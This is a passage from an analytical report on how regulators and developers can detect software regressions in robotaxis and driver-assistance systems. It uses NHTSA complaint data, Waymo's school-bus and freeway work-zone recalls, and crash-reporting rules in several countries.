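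Tesla had received 25,731 reports, about 22 for every complaint to NHTSA. After removing duplicates, NHTSA put the total at 25,900. It also lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If these cover all the reports, each affected car accounts for about seven reports on average, and about one car in 200 had a complaint. A statistical test should therefore not treat every report as an independent event.

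The timing of the complaints is hard to interpret. NHTSA noted that Tesla's complaint and field data partly matched the move to cameras alone, but that complaints to the agency also coincided with a Tesla recall in 2021, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Yet NHTSA received between five and six complaints a day from the opening of the investigation to early May, slightly more than in the preceding weeks. The updates may have taken time to work, or publicity may have prompted drivers to report earlier incidents.

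The complaints also don't show whether the missing radar or the new software was responsible. The cars lost their radar and received software designed to work without it, so comparing them with older cars tests both changes together. The updates in early 2022 would be a better test of software, because the cars' sensors stayed the same, but NHTSA's closing document doesn't give the rates of unexpected braking per mile before and after those updates. Tesla could estimate these rates from its logs by counting sudden slowdowns on a clear road that the driver overrode with the accelerator, then dividing by the miles driven with the system on.

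Incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The decline is steep enough that the updates probably helped. But complaints would also have fallen if drivers had got used to the braking, lost interest in reporting it or stopped using the system.

### Four reports about school zones

An inquiry can start with only a few reports and no crashes. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and on 9 October it opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, 2026). The file covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes and four reports, one made to the agency and three from social media. The petition included the social media reports, and the report to the agency may be the petition itself, so all four could have come from one person.

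Disproportionality methods don't help here. People post videos of robotaxis because the cars did something wrong, so the share of videos that show speeding doesn't indicate how often robotaxis speed. The reports also don't show whether a recent release introduced the behaviour or the cars have always driven this way.

But one clear video can establish that a car broke the speed limit, and this allegation is unusually easy to check. Four reports are enough to justify requesting Tesla's logs, which should show where each car was and how fast it was going. Schools publish their hours, so NHTSA could then calculate, for each software version, the share of trips through active school zones in which a car was speeding.

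### How NHTSA screens complaints

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation (DOT OIG) has repeatedly audited how NHTSA looks for patterns in complaints that may need investigation. DOT OIG's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) reports that one employee read every new complaint, roughly 330 a day, while spending about half of each day on other work. This employee decided within seconds whether a complaint mattered and passed about 10% to eight colleagues for closer review.

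The employee estimated that 50% to 75% of complaints named the wrong part of the car and that about 25% contained too little information to judge. Carmakers' reports had similar problems. NHTSA gave them 24 categories for vehicles with over 15,000 components, and its staff told the auditors that some companies wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire. Errors like these scatter reports of one fault across several categories, which weakens any disproportionality ratio.

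NHTSA ran statistical tests on the carmakers' figures, but DOT OIG found that NHTSA had not consistently worked out what results to expect if there were no defects. NHTSA therefore couldn't distinguish a real trend from random variation.

The audit came after NHTSA failed to identify a fault in General Motors ignition switches that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. NHTSA had received 9,266 complaints about the affected models between 2003 and the recall in February 2014, though many concerned other problems. In one early complaint, which NHTSA's contractors filed under headlight switches, a driver described the engine cutting out three times after a knee touched the keys.

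DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) found a larger and better organised office that was still slow. In 2019, NHTSA received 75,267 complaints, judged that 32,482 needed further review, and opened 88 investigations. Carmakers often agreed to a recall before NHTSA opened an investigation, so the number of investigations understates the effect of the complaints. Of 35 investigations that the auditors sampled, 33 missed NHTSA's time targets. The target for a preliminary investigation was 120 days. The later preliminary investigation into Tesla braking took more than four years, and driving software can go through many releases in that time.

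NHTSA scores potential defects to decide which to pursue first, but 74 of the 182 under review in September 2021 had no priority score. Staff could also escalate a topic if it was of "high interest", a term the agency had not defined. Officials told the auditors that media attention or a connection with driver assistance could qualify. Publicity can therefore both bring in complaints and raise their priority.

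NHTSA accepted most of the auditors' recommendations. The audit is over three years old, and DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists no new audits of NHTSA between October 2025 and March 2026, so it is unclear how much has improved.

### Screening complaints by computer

Software can read every complaint, which one employee could not. Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues analysed 2.05 million NHTSA complaints from 1995 to 2025 in *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*. Without mileage data, they compared shares of complaints instead of raw counts, and gave more weight to differences based on more complaints. Their system raises an alarm when complaints about one component of a vehicle model are unusually high on average over 180 days. It found 15,490 such episodes. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then summarised the complaints in each episode, but it was not used to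 raise the alarms.

Jones and colleagues tested whether their system could have given early warning of the General Motors ignition fault. It flagged 19 of the 24 recalled models, an average of 7.4 years before the recall. This is encouraging, but they knew which fault they were looking for and selected electrical episodes whose summaries contained the word "ignition". Most of the 15,490 episodes have no known right answer, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Jones and colleagues also note that complaints did not rise before many recalls.

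The method would be too slow for most software releases. A 180-day window is more than three times as long as the seven-week rollout of Waymo's November 2024 release. The system also groups complaints by model and component, not by version, and software faults are hard to assign to a component. Episodes in the "other or unknown" category have risen sharply since about 2015, and Jones and colleagues found that most involved failures across several systems, such as electronic modules, sensors and displays.

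Language models might help by extracting details that the form doesn't ask for, such as whether the driver mentions a recent update, but they can't recover a version number that the driver didn't know. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) tests them on a related task, extracting coded facts from accounts of fatal crashes in Arkansas.

Developers of such tools also need to test them carefully. *The record is part of the task* (2026), which tests text classifiers on NHTSA recall notices, found that 39% of the passages describing a defect's consequences were exact copies of another notice's. The researchers never divided notices with identical text between the training and test data, so that a classifier couldn't score well just by recognising a passage. Duplicate complaints need the same precaution. Jones and colleagues are sceptical of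 studies that report great success at predicting recalls, because many divide the data at random, which lets a model learn from complaints filed after the recall it is supposed to predict.

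## Recalls and defect investigations as case studies

Unlike most complaints, a recall notice identifies the software version. When Waymo recalls software, it tells NHTSA which releases had the fault, when the known incidents happened and when the cars received the fix. These notices are the best public evidence of how long a bad release can stay on the road. They are less useful for judging whether a fix worked, because they don't give how often the cars encountered the situation where the fault occurred.

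### The school-bus release

Waymo's software has features meant to make a car move if it is blocking what the company calls a priority vehicle, a category that includes public buses and school buses. Waymo told NHTSA that these features predated the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

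The harm came from an old feature acting on new predictions. Engineers who tested only the prediction method could have found it more accurate on average and still missed the harm.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
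| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The correction reaches every affected car |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
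| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo's monitoring detected the event of 22 September, but staff realized only later that it was the first of a series. The delay is understandable, since one car passing one bus could be an isolated mistake. Engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in the rate of such events, when the release was already on most of the fleet. Waymo decided on a correction 38 days after the first known event and finished installing it eight weeks after that event.

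It isn't clear whether Waymo or the public noticed the pattern first. Waymo says only that its engineers discovered it in October, the month NHTSA opened its investigation. The investigation began with a single incident, in which a car came out of a side street and turned left around a stopped bus, passing close to children getting off.

The staged rollout apparently did not reveal the fault. For about four weeks, only part of the fleet had the release, and the school year had already begun in Austin. Waymo has not linked any event from those weeks to the fault. The updated cars may have met too few school buses for the fault to show, or they may have passed some without anyone keeping count.

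The recall date is a poor guide to when the cars were dangerous. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, 23 days after the last car had received the correction. An analyst who compared incidents before and after the filing would therefore count three weeks of corrected driving as faulty.

### What the bus cameras recorded

Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said officers found the Waymo violations by reviewing the recordings after the incident in Georgia became public, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had not reported any trouble with Waymo cars, so a district without cameras might never have learned of such violations.

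The officers found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the 19 are missing from its count. Some of those may have happened before the release was widespread, and others may have had a different cause. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, a period that starts three months before the faulty release. If any of the nine happened in May, Waymo's cars were sometimes passing school buses even before the regression, and fully correcting the August fault would not have eliminated the violations.

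On 20 November, lawyers for the Austin school district (Austin ISD) wrote to Waymo that its cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week. They added that five of the 19 violations had come after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which said that software updates were in place. But the 12-day rollout only began on 5 November, and all five violations happened by 14 November, so the cars involved may not have had the correction yet. Waymo could settle this by looking up the software version each car was running.

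The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo declined. It said the mid-November updates had improved its cars' performance around school buses beyond that of human drivers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*.

That claim could be true. Drivers of all kinds illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo accounts for a tiny share of these violations but also a tiny share of the traffic, so a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that Waymo's vehicles and human drivers each encountered. Even if Waymo did better than human drivers, that would not show that the correction had removed the fault.

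### Most incidents came after the correction

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to investigate whether Waymo's school-bus correction was an adequate remedy. The agency wrote that "a majority" of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the correction. It kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

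A majority sounds damning, but the two periods differ greatly in length. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout. About 40 school weeks passed between then and the recall query, leaving out a ten-week summer holiday. If the cars passed one stopped bus a week before the correction, and met the same number of buses each week throughout, the totals would be:

| Fall in the weekly rate after the correction | Incidents before | Incidents after | Share after |
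|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 40 | 83% |
| Half | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| Three quarters | 8 | 10 | 56% |
| 90% | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 8 | 2 | 20% |

Because the later period is five times as long, it would still contain most of the incidents even if the correction had cut the rate by three quarters. Its share falls to half only when the rate falls by 80%, or by 90% if the cars met twice as many buses a week in the later period. So "a majority" suggests that the correction was far from complete, but it is compatible with anything from no improvement to a large one.

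If, as Waymo replied, there were no incidents after March, every incident after the November correction fell within about 15 school weeks. For these to outnumber the incidents of the eight weeks before the correction, the weekly rate must have stayed above 8/15, or 53%, of its old level. The correction would then have cut the rate by less than half, and something Waymo did later would have stopped the remaining incidents.

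Austin's figures are only loosely consistent with that reading. School Transportation News reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, five more than it had by mid-November. Allowing for holidays, those five came in about six school weeks, compared with 19 in the previous 12 or 13, so the rate fell by about 45%. The 95% interval for that change, calculated with the exact method for comparing two rates, runs from a fall of 84% to a rise of about 50%, so the improvement could be due to chance.

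The lack of citations since March is stronger evidence about the present software. By early November 2026, Austin had had roughly 20 more school weeks, in which Waymo would have had 30 violations at the old pace of 1.5 a week. With no citations in that time, the rate is very unlikely to be more than a tenth of what it was, provided that the cameras and the police worked as before and Waymo was driving as much in the areas where school buses stop. Not every incident leads to a citation, however, and the first known event of September 2025 did not.

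Publicity could also distort the comparison. Atlanta's schools have told their bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo car near a stop, which could raise only the later count. The effect is smaller in Austin, because the officers could search recordings made before the publicity and found violations going back to the start of term.

### The same behaviour with another cause

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This preliminary account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the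 bus.

This failure was different from the one Waymo's recall addressed. The car had stopped and asked for help, and a human assistant gave the wrong answer. The November software was meant to prevent cases where a car drove on because it might be blocking the bus. Even if it had worked perfectly, it would not have corrected the assistant's answer. Yet the 12 January and 22 September incidents look the same in a list, because in both a Waymo car stopped or slowed for a bus and then passed it.

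The two failures might be connected. A car that waits longer at a school bus has more time to send a remote assistant a query about whether it may go, so the correction could have replaced some software errors with human ones. Waymo could check this by comparing how often its cars sent such queries before and after November 2025. If this explanation is right, the remedy achieved its narrow purpose but was still inadequate.

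One later incident is harder to explain. On 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, a bus camera filmed another Waymo car passing the bus, which had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The footage proves that the behaviour had not stopped, and the district took it as proof that the correction had failed. An investigator would need the car's logs to find out why it passed. The logs should show whether its software was still trying to clear the way for the bus, failed to recognise the signals, or followed advice from a person.

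NHTSA says it aims to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency had already asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered. With those counts and the software version each car was running, NHTSA could replace "a majority" with an incident rate for each release.

### Gates and chains: a fault that no release introduced

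The recall for collisions with gates and chains covers all software from March 2022 until the release of 7 November 2024, so there is no earlier, safer version to compare it with. In the school-bus recall, by contrast, the affected software begins with one release and ends with another.

NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024 and soon sent Waymo a list of seven collisions, the oldest from 4 December 2022. Waymo told NHTSA that its staff had already identified such barriers as an area for improvement and were working on updates. Waymo also gave NHTSA details of nine more collisions, the last of which happened during the rollout of the final update.

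More than two years passed between the first collision on NHTSA's list and the day the last car received the remedy. If every version was about equally likely to hit a gate, comparing each release with the one before it would not have shortened that delay.

Waymo says the November 2024 release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, but it doesn't claim to have eliminated them and gives no figures. Sixteen such collisions in two years is about one every six and a half weeks. At that rate, an unchanged fleet would have about a 26% chance of going two months without one, so a month or two without a collision after the rollout would have been weak evidence of improvement. It would take about 20 weeks without one to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen at all.

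Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 1 May 2025 to meet its reporting obligations. The rollout had ended four months earlier, so the recall notice described software that none of Waymo's cars was still running.

### Freeway work zones: two recalls in five months

The start of the trouble with freeway construction zones is much harder to date. On 11 April 2026, one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned work zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed how its operation responds to closures, and lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

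The 13 entries happened on only three days, and cars with the same software may all make the same mistake at the same closure, so the entries are weaker statistical evidence than 13 unconnected events would be. The repetition is still useful to engineers because it suggests that the fault is systematic and that a simulator could reproduce it.

Waymo gave two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave more weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In the version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo filed on 17 June, the affected software is dated from 17 March 2022 to 19 May 2026. The first date is the same as in the gate recall, and the second is the day Waymo restricted freeway driving, so neither identifies a release that made the cars worse.

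Two explanations fit these dates. The software may always have been poor at recognising closed lanes, and the fault may have shown only when the cars started driving on freeways more. Or a release in early 2026 may have changed how the software weighs one hazard against another, as the August 2025 release changed its predictions. Waymo could test this by running its 2025 software in simulations of the April and May closures. If the older versions stayed out of the closed lanes, the newer software had regressed.

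Waymo told NHTSA in an amended filing of 2 July that the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. The remedy also improved the handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June.

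*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November and reported no collisions or injuries.

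Eleven entries after the remedy show that it did not solve the problem, but it may still have had some effect. As in the school-bus case, nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures the cars met in the spring and in the autumn, so the counts alone can't rule that out. The remedy was also supposed to make cars slow down inside a work zone. An entry at 25 mph is less dangerous than one at 65, but the count treats them the same. A fair test of the June software would compare speeds as well as entries.

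It is also possible that the June remedy worked and a later release undid it. The incidents in the new recall begin on 1 October, three months after the installation ended. If there were no incidents in between, and the cars were driving on freeways regularly, this would suggest a new regression. But Waymo returned to freeways gradually, and 1 October may just be the date its review began. The new recall also covers the sixth generation of Waymo's system, which the June recall did not, so some of the cars had different hardware.

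The November update raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. There were eight incidents in the 37 days before it and three in the three days after it. If all 11 were independent and the rate had not changed, at least three would fall in those last three days about 4% of the time, which suggests that the update made things worse. But the last three incidents happened on one day. If they are counted as one occasion and the earlier eight as separate ones, at least one of the nine occasions would fall after the update about half the time at an unchanged rate, so the counts are no longer evidence that the update did harm. The update still failed to prevent the kind of incident it was meant to make less likely.

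### California's freeway ban

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways without waiting for a comparison of rates. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Rivers reported that the department's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, cited recurring entries into work zones where people, vehicles and equipment were present. Soon afterwards, Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide.

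The department had to decide whether to suspend the service, which is a simpler question than whether a release had made the fleet less safe. Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered closed lanes despite a recall in June, and a car that does so where people are working could kill someone. Whether the fault dates from 2022 or from the last update matters little for deciding to suspend the service, but a great deal for deciding when to lift the suspension. If one release caused the problem, Waymo can identify the change and correct it, but if the software has never been reliable around closed lanes, Waymo has to show that a new ability works.

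The service also produces no new evidence about freeway closures during the ban, because its cars stay off freeways. Waymo can still test in simulation, on closed tracks and in cars with trained drivers. When the service returns, it will probably have new software, different route limits and closer supervision, so any before-and-after comparison will combine the effects of all three.

Waymo is using the restriction as its remedy for now. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes the final correction for closed lanes as still in development. The second recall of 19 November concerns cars that did not stay stopped for police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already sent out an update for it.

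### How long the faults lasted

| Fault | Release that introduced it | First event in the recall record | Remedy on all cars | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | None identified; affected software starts in March 2022 | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | 12 May 2025 |
| School buses | 20 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025; NHTSA is reviewing whether it was adequate | 10 December 2025 |
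| Flooded roads | None identified | 20 April 2026 | Interim limits on driving by 6 May 2026 | 6 May 2026 |
| Freeway work zones | None identified; affected software starts in March 2022 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | None identified | October 2026 | None yet; cars are off freeways | 19 November 2026 |

Outsiders can calculate the full delay only for the school-bus fault, because no other fault has a known starting release. The faulty version was in use somewhere in the fleet for 89 days, from its release to the end of the fix's rollout.

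The time to a remedy also depends on how Waymo chose to respond. The flooded-road recall began with one incident in San Antonio, in which an empty car slowed down at a flooded stretch of road and then drove into the water, according to Transport Topics. Waymo filed the recall sixteen days later, after limiting its cars' access to faster roads where flash floods were likely. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on such roads the car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that might be impassable.

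One flood was too little data for any statistical test to raise an alarm. Waymo's staff could act because they understood the failure. The software had detected the water and then done the wrong thing, and it would probably do the same in the next flood. A single event can justify a recall if its mechanism is known. Without a known mechanism, engineers may be unsure what to correct even after a dozen events.

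Restricting where the cars drive was usually the fastest protection. Waymo ended most of the freeway risk the day after the May incidents, six weeks before every car had the new software. When the school-bus fault arose, the district asked Waymo to pause at certain hours, but Waymo relied on the software instead.

### Regressions that never become recalls

A regression enters the recall record only if somebody detects it, traces it to the software and judges it serious enough to report. Even a large collection of recalls would therefore give misleading estimates of how often updates go wrong or how quickly developers notice.

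All six Waymo recalls described here concern behaviour that anyone can recognise in a video. The cars hit gates, passed school buses, drove into water, entered work zones and closed lanes, or ignored a police officer. None concerns a release that made ordinary collisions at junctions 20% more frequent. There may have been no such release, but there would be no recall even if there had been one, because a 20% rise in injury crashes would take about five years to detect at Waymo's mid-2026 mileage, even with half the fleet on each version.

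Recorded delays are also biased towards the short ones. Imagine 100 regressions that would each take developers an average of 20 weeks to notice, with the chance of noticing the same every week. The next release arrives after eight weeks and happens to remove the fault. The share that developers notice in time is

1 − e^(−8/20) = 33%

The other 67 regressions disappear without anyone knowing they existed. Among the 33 that enter the record, the average delay is 3.7 weeks. Someone who studied only those would conclude that developers catch regressions in less than a month, when the typical regression would have taken almost five months to catch. In practice, the next release often keeps the fault, and some faults last for years, as the gates and chains did. The bias is strongest for regressions that last only one version.

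The number of recalls is no better as a measure of safety. Waymo filed four between May and November 2026. Its software may have got worse, but its fleet was also larger, was driving in more places and was under closer scrutiny from schools, reporters and two regulators. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly and reports what it finds will have more recalls than one that doesn't look. The violations in Austin were found only when someone played back the district's recordings, which had contained them for weeks.

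The number of vehicles in a recall can also mislead. The school-bus notice lists 3,067 vehicles, an estimated 100% of which had the defect. In a recall for a badly made part, that percentage could indicate how many cars were likely to fail. Here it means only that all the cars ran the same software. The figure would be 100% whether the fault appeared every day or once in a million miles.

Recalls can also make remedies look better than they are, because developers tend to act after a cluster of incidents that may be partly bad luck. If a fault that averages two incidents a month causes five in one month, the next month will probably have fewer, whether or not the remedy works. An analyst can reduce this bias by leaving the cluster that prompted the recall out of the baseline, but with faults this rare, few other incidents may remain for comparison.

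## What regulators can require developers to disclose about each version

Recall notices appear only after a developer has found a fault and decided to report it. A regulator or researcher who wants to find a regression independently needs five kinds of data:

- the exact software version each car was running when it crashed or broke a traffic law
- the exposure on each version, in a unit that suits the behaviour, such as stopped school buses met
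- the number of cars on each version on each day of a rollout
- a dated log of what each release changed
- counts of near misses and other proxy events, under a definition that stays the same between releases

A robotaxi operator can get most of this from its own records. US regulators can also demand it, but they mainly do so after they suspect a fault.

### What NHTSA asked Waymo

On 3 December 2025, nearly seven weeks into its school-bus investigation, NHTSA sent Waymo 12 requests that nearly cover all five. NHTSA asked for the software version involved in every known incident from the previous three years, "at a level of specificity to capture software and hardware updates". It also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident, which would help show whether a rise in the incident count came from worse driving or from people looking harder.

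NHTSA asked Waymo for a log of every change since March 2020 that might relate to the behaviour. For each change, Waymo had to give the date, the reason, the versions before and after, the cars that received it, and whether and when the old version left service. The log also had to include any related changes Waymo might make in the following 120 days. NHTSA also asked about Waymo's tests and the measures it used to judge safety.

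The most useful question was how many times each car had met a stopped school bus. Mileage is a poor substitute, as this invented example shows:

| | Old version, June to mid-September | New version, mid-September to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 30 million | 20 million |
| Stopped school buses met | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Buses passed illegally | 2 | 12 |
| Violations per million miles | 0.07 | 0.60 |
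| Violations per 1,000 buses | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The new version looks nine times as bad as the old one per mile but is no worse per school bus encountered, because the old version did most of its driving while schools were closed. If the new version had done most of its driving during closures instead, the per-mile rate would have hidden a real regression just as easily.

NHTSA asked for only one total per car, the number of buses it had met in its whole time on the road. If a car has met 340 buses and passed two of them on the August 2025 release, the total doesn't show how many it met on that release. NHTSA could solve this by asking for the running total on the day each version arrived. If the car had met 300 buses when it received the August release and 340 when it received the correction, it met 40 on the faulty software. The count should also come from one detection method applied to every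 version's recordings.

Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to reply, five months after the faulty release and two months after the correction reached every car. Failing to answer fully can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. The public may still not see the answers, because a company can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential and file a redacted copy.

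### The standing crash-reporting order

NHTSA gets its routine data through an order it first issued in 2021. The current text, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. Companies must report a crash within five days if it involves a death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing, and report many of the less serious crashes monthly.

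A "crash" requires a physical impact, so a robotaxi that drives past a school bus without touching anything produces no report, however often this happens.

The report form has a field for the software version, but developers can fill it with a trade name or similar label. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14846* (2026) reproduces a typical public entry, about a Waymo car that another vehicle hit on a freeway in Daly City, California, in April 2026. The entry lists the version as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10" and gives the time of the crash as 10:13, but omits the day. If a crash happened during the 12-day rollout of Waymo's school-bus correction, an outsider could not tell from an entry like this whether the car had the old software or the new. NHTSA has the full date and vehicle number, so it could ask Waymo which version the car had.

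Companies may also claim confidentiality for three fields: the version, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objects that companies should rarely be able to keep the details of a public-road crash secret.

The order doesn't require companies to report mileage. In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting the reports for three more years. In its notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it refused requests to add mileage. It described the order as an early-warning system, not a way to compare technologies fairly, and said it could obtain mileage in follow-up investigations. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

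This is reasonable if each report prompts an engineer to look at one crash. It is much less suitable for finding a release that makes ordinary crashes 50% more frequent, because no single report will look unusual enough to prompt a follow-up. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA gives over-the-air updates as one reason for requiring monthly rather than quarterly reports. But monthly reports are of limited help if they list the same version name for crashes on different releases.

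Changes to the crash-reporting order can also look like changes in safety. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash solely because a car needed towing, as Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* explains. A software update released that month would appear to reduce crashes even if it had no effect on safety.

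A company must report a crash only if it has "notice" of it, from any source. Consumer Reports cites the federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators contacted it after a month. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that collection to transmit crash data. If a carmaker adds automatic crash alerts in the same release as new driving software, its reported crashes will probably rise even if the new software is just as safe.

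### California's rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles finalised regulations on 28 April 2026 that come closer to supplying an event rate. The department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. Some provisions took effect immediately and others are being phased in, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Robotaxi companies must still meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, according to Inside Global Tech.

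An analyst with regular mileage and collision figures could calculate whether a fleet's crash rate rose after a known release date. The department's list does not include a breakdown by software version, so the figures would mix the old and new versions during a rollout. Hard-braking data adds many more events to analyze, though hard braking is an imperfect proxy for crashes.

Since July 2026, California has allowed police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices could reveal faults that don't cause crashes, but only if an officer sees the violation or someone supplies a recording.

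### Update and reporting rules outside the United States

UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to operate a software update management system, in which they record what each update changes, which vehicles it is for, and whether it affects safety or any feature that regulators have approved. Auditors can inspect these records. The regulation has covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, but the United States does not apply it.

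Sanghi notes that neither this regulation nor ISO 24089, the related international standard, prescribes a particular kind of rollout. But a manufacturer that updates its cars in stages can keep a pre-release assessment, a log of each decision to expand the rollout with the measurements behind it, and a report on the results. It can also record which cars were eligible and which installed the update. An auditor with these records could compare the updated cars with those still waiting. The regulation requires the update records but not a crash rate for each version.

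Regulation 156 also uses an identification number for approved software, which the manufacturer must change when an update needs a new or extended approval. Two releases can share a number but behave differently if neither needed such an approval. The number has the same weakness as the American version field, although the manufacturer's internal records should be more precise.

UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, requires manufacturers to notify the approval authority of safety-critical events they become aware of. It counts events that occur while the system is on or within five seconds after it turns off, whereas the US order uses 30 seconds. A crash ten seconds after the driver switches the system off would therefore count only in the United States, so analysts should not combine the two sets of figures.

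European Union rules for fully automated vehicles, in force since August 2022, require manufacturers to report serious safety problems promptly and send authorities a yearly report on performance. Prompt reports could reveal a severe fault if the manufacturer recognises it. A yearly total is unlikely to reveal a regression that lasted two months, because it combines several releases.

A UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body for a vote scheduled for June. The draft combines audits of the developer, tests, a documented argument that the system is safe, and reporting from vehicles in service. Such regulations normally take effect about six months after adoption, so the draft's reporting requirements could not provide data on releases from 2025 or most of 2026.

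Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government broader powers. It can make data sharing a condition of authorising a vehicle, demand information from the responsible company, and act against the company if the vehicle commits a traffic offence while driving itself. Hiding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish annual reports. It plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The value of the data will depend on whether the detailed rules require companies to report how much their vehicles drove on each software release.

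China relies more on controlling updates before release. Since 2021, manufacturers have needed the industry ministry's approval to add or update automated driving functions remotely. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator tightened the filing requirements for other over-the-air updates and stressed that updates that fix safety defects fall under the recall rules. A national standard for software updates, similar to UN Regulation 156, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. These rules give the authorities a dated record of changes, but filings made before release can't include data on later crashes.

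### Approving future updates in advance

American medical-device law offers a compromise between regulators approving every update and only hearing about problems later. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve predetermined change control plans. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

A company submits the plan along with the device. It contains three parts:

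1. A description of the changes the company expects to make, such as retraining an algorithm on scans from a new type of machine.
2. A protocol for making and testing each change, including the data, the performance measures, the pass marks and the way users will receive the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

After approval, the company can release an update under the plan without a new application, as long as the update fits the plan and passes the tests. The company keeps the test results in its own quality records, where FDA inspectors can examine them.

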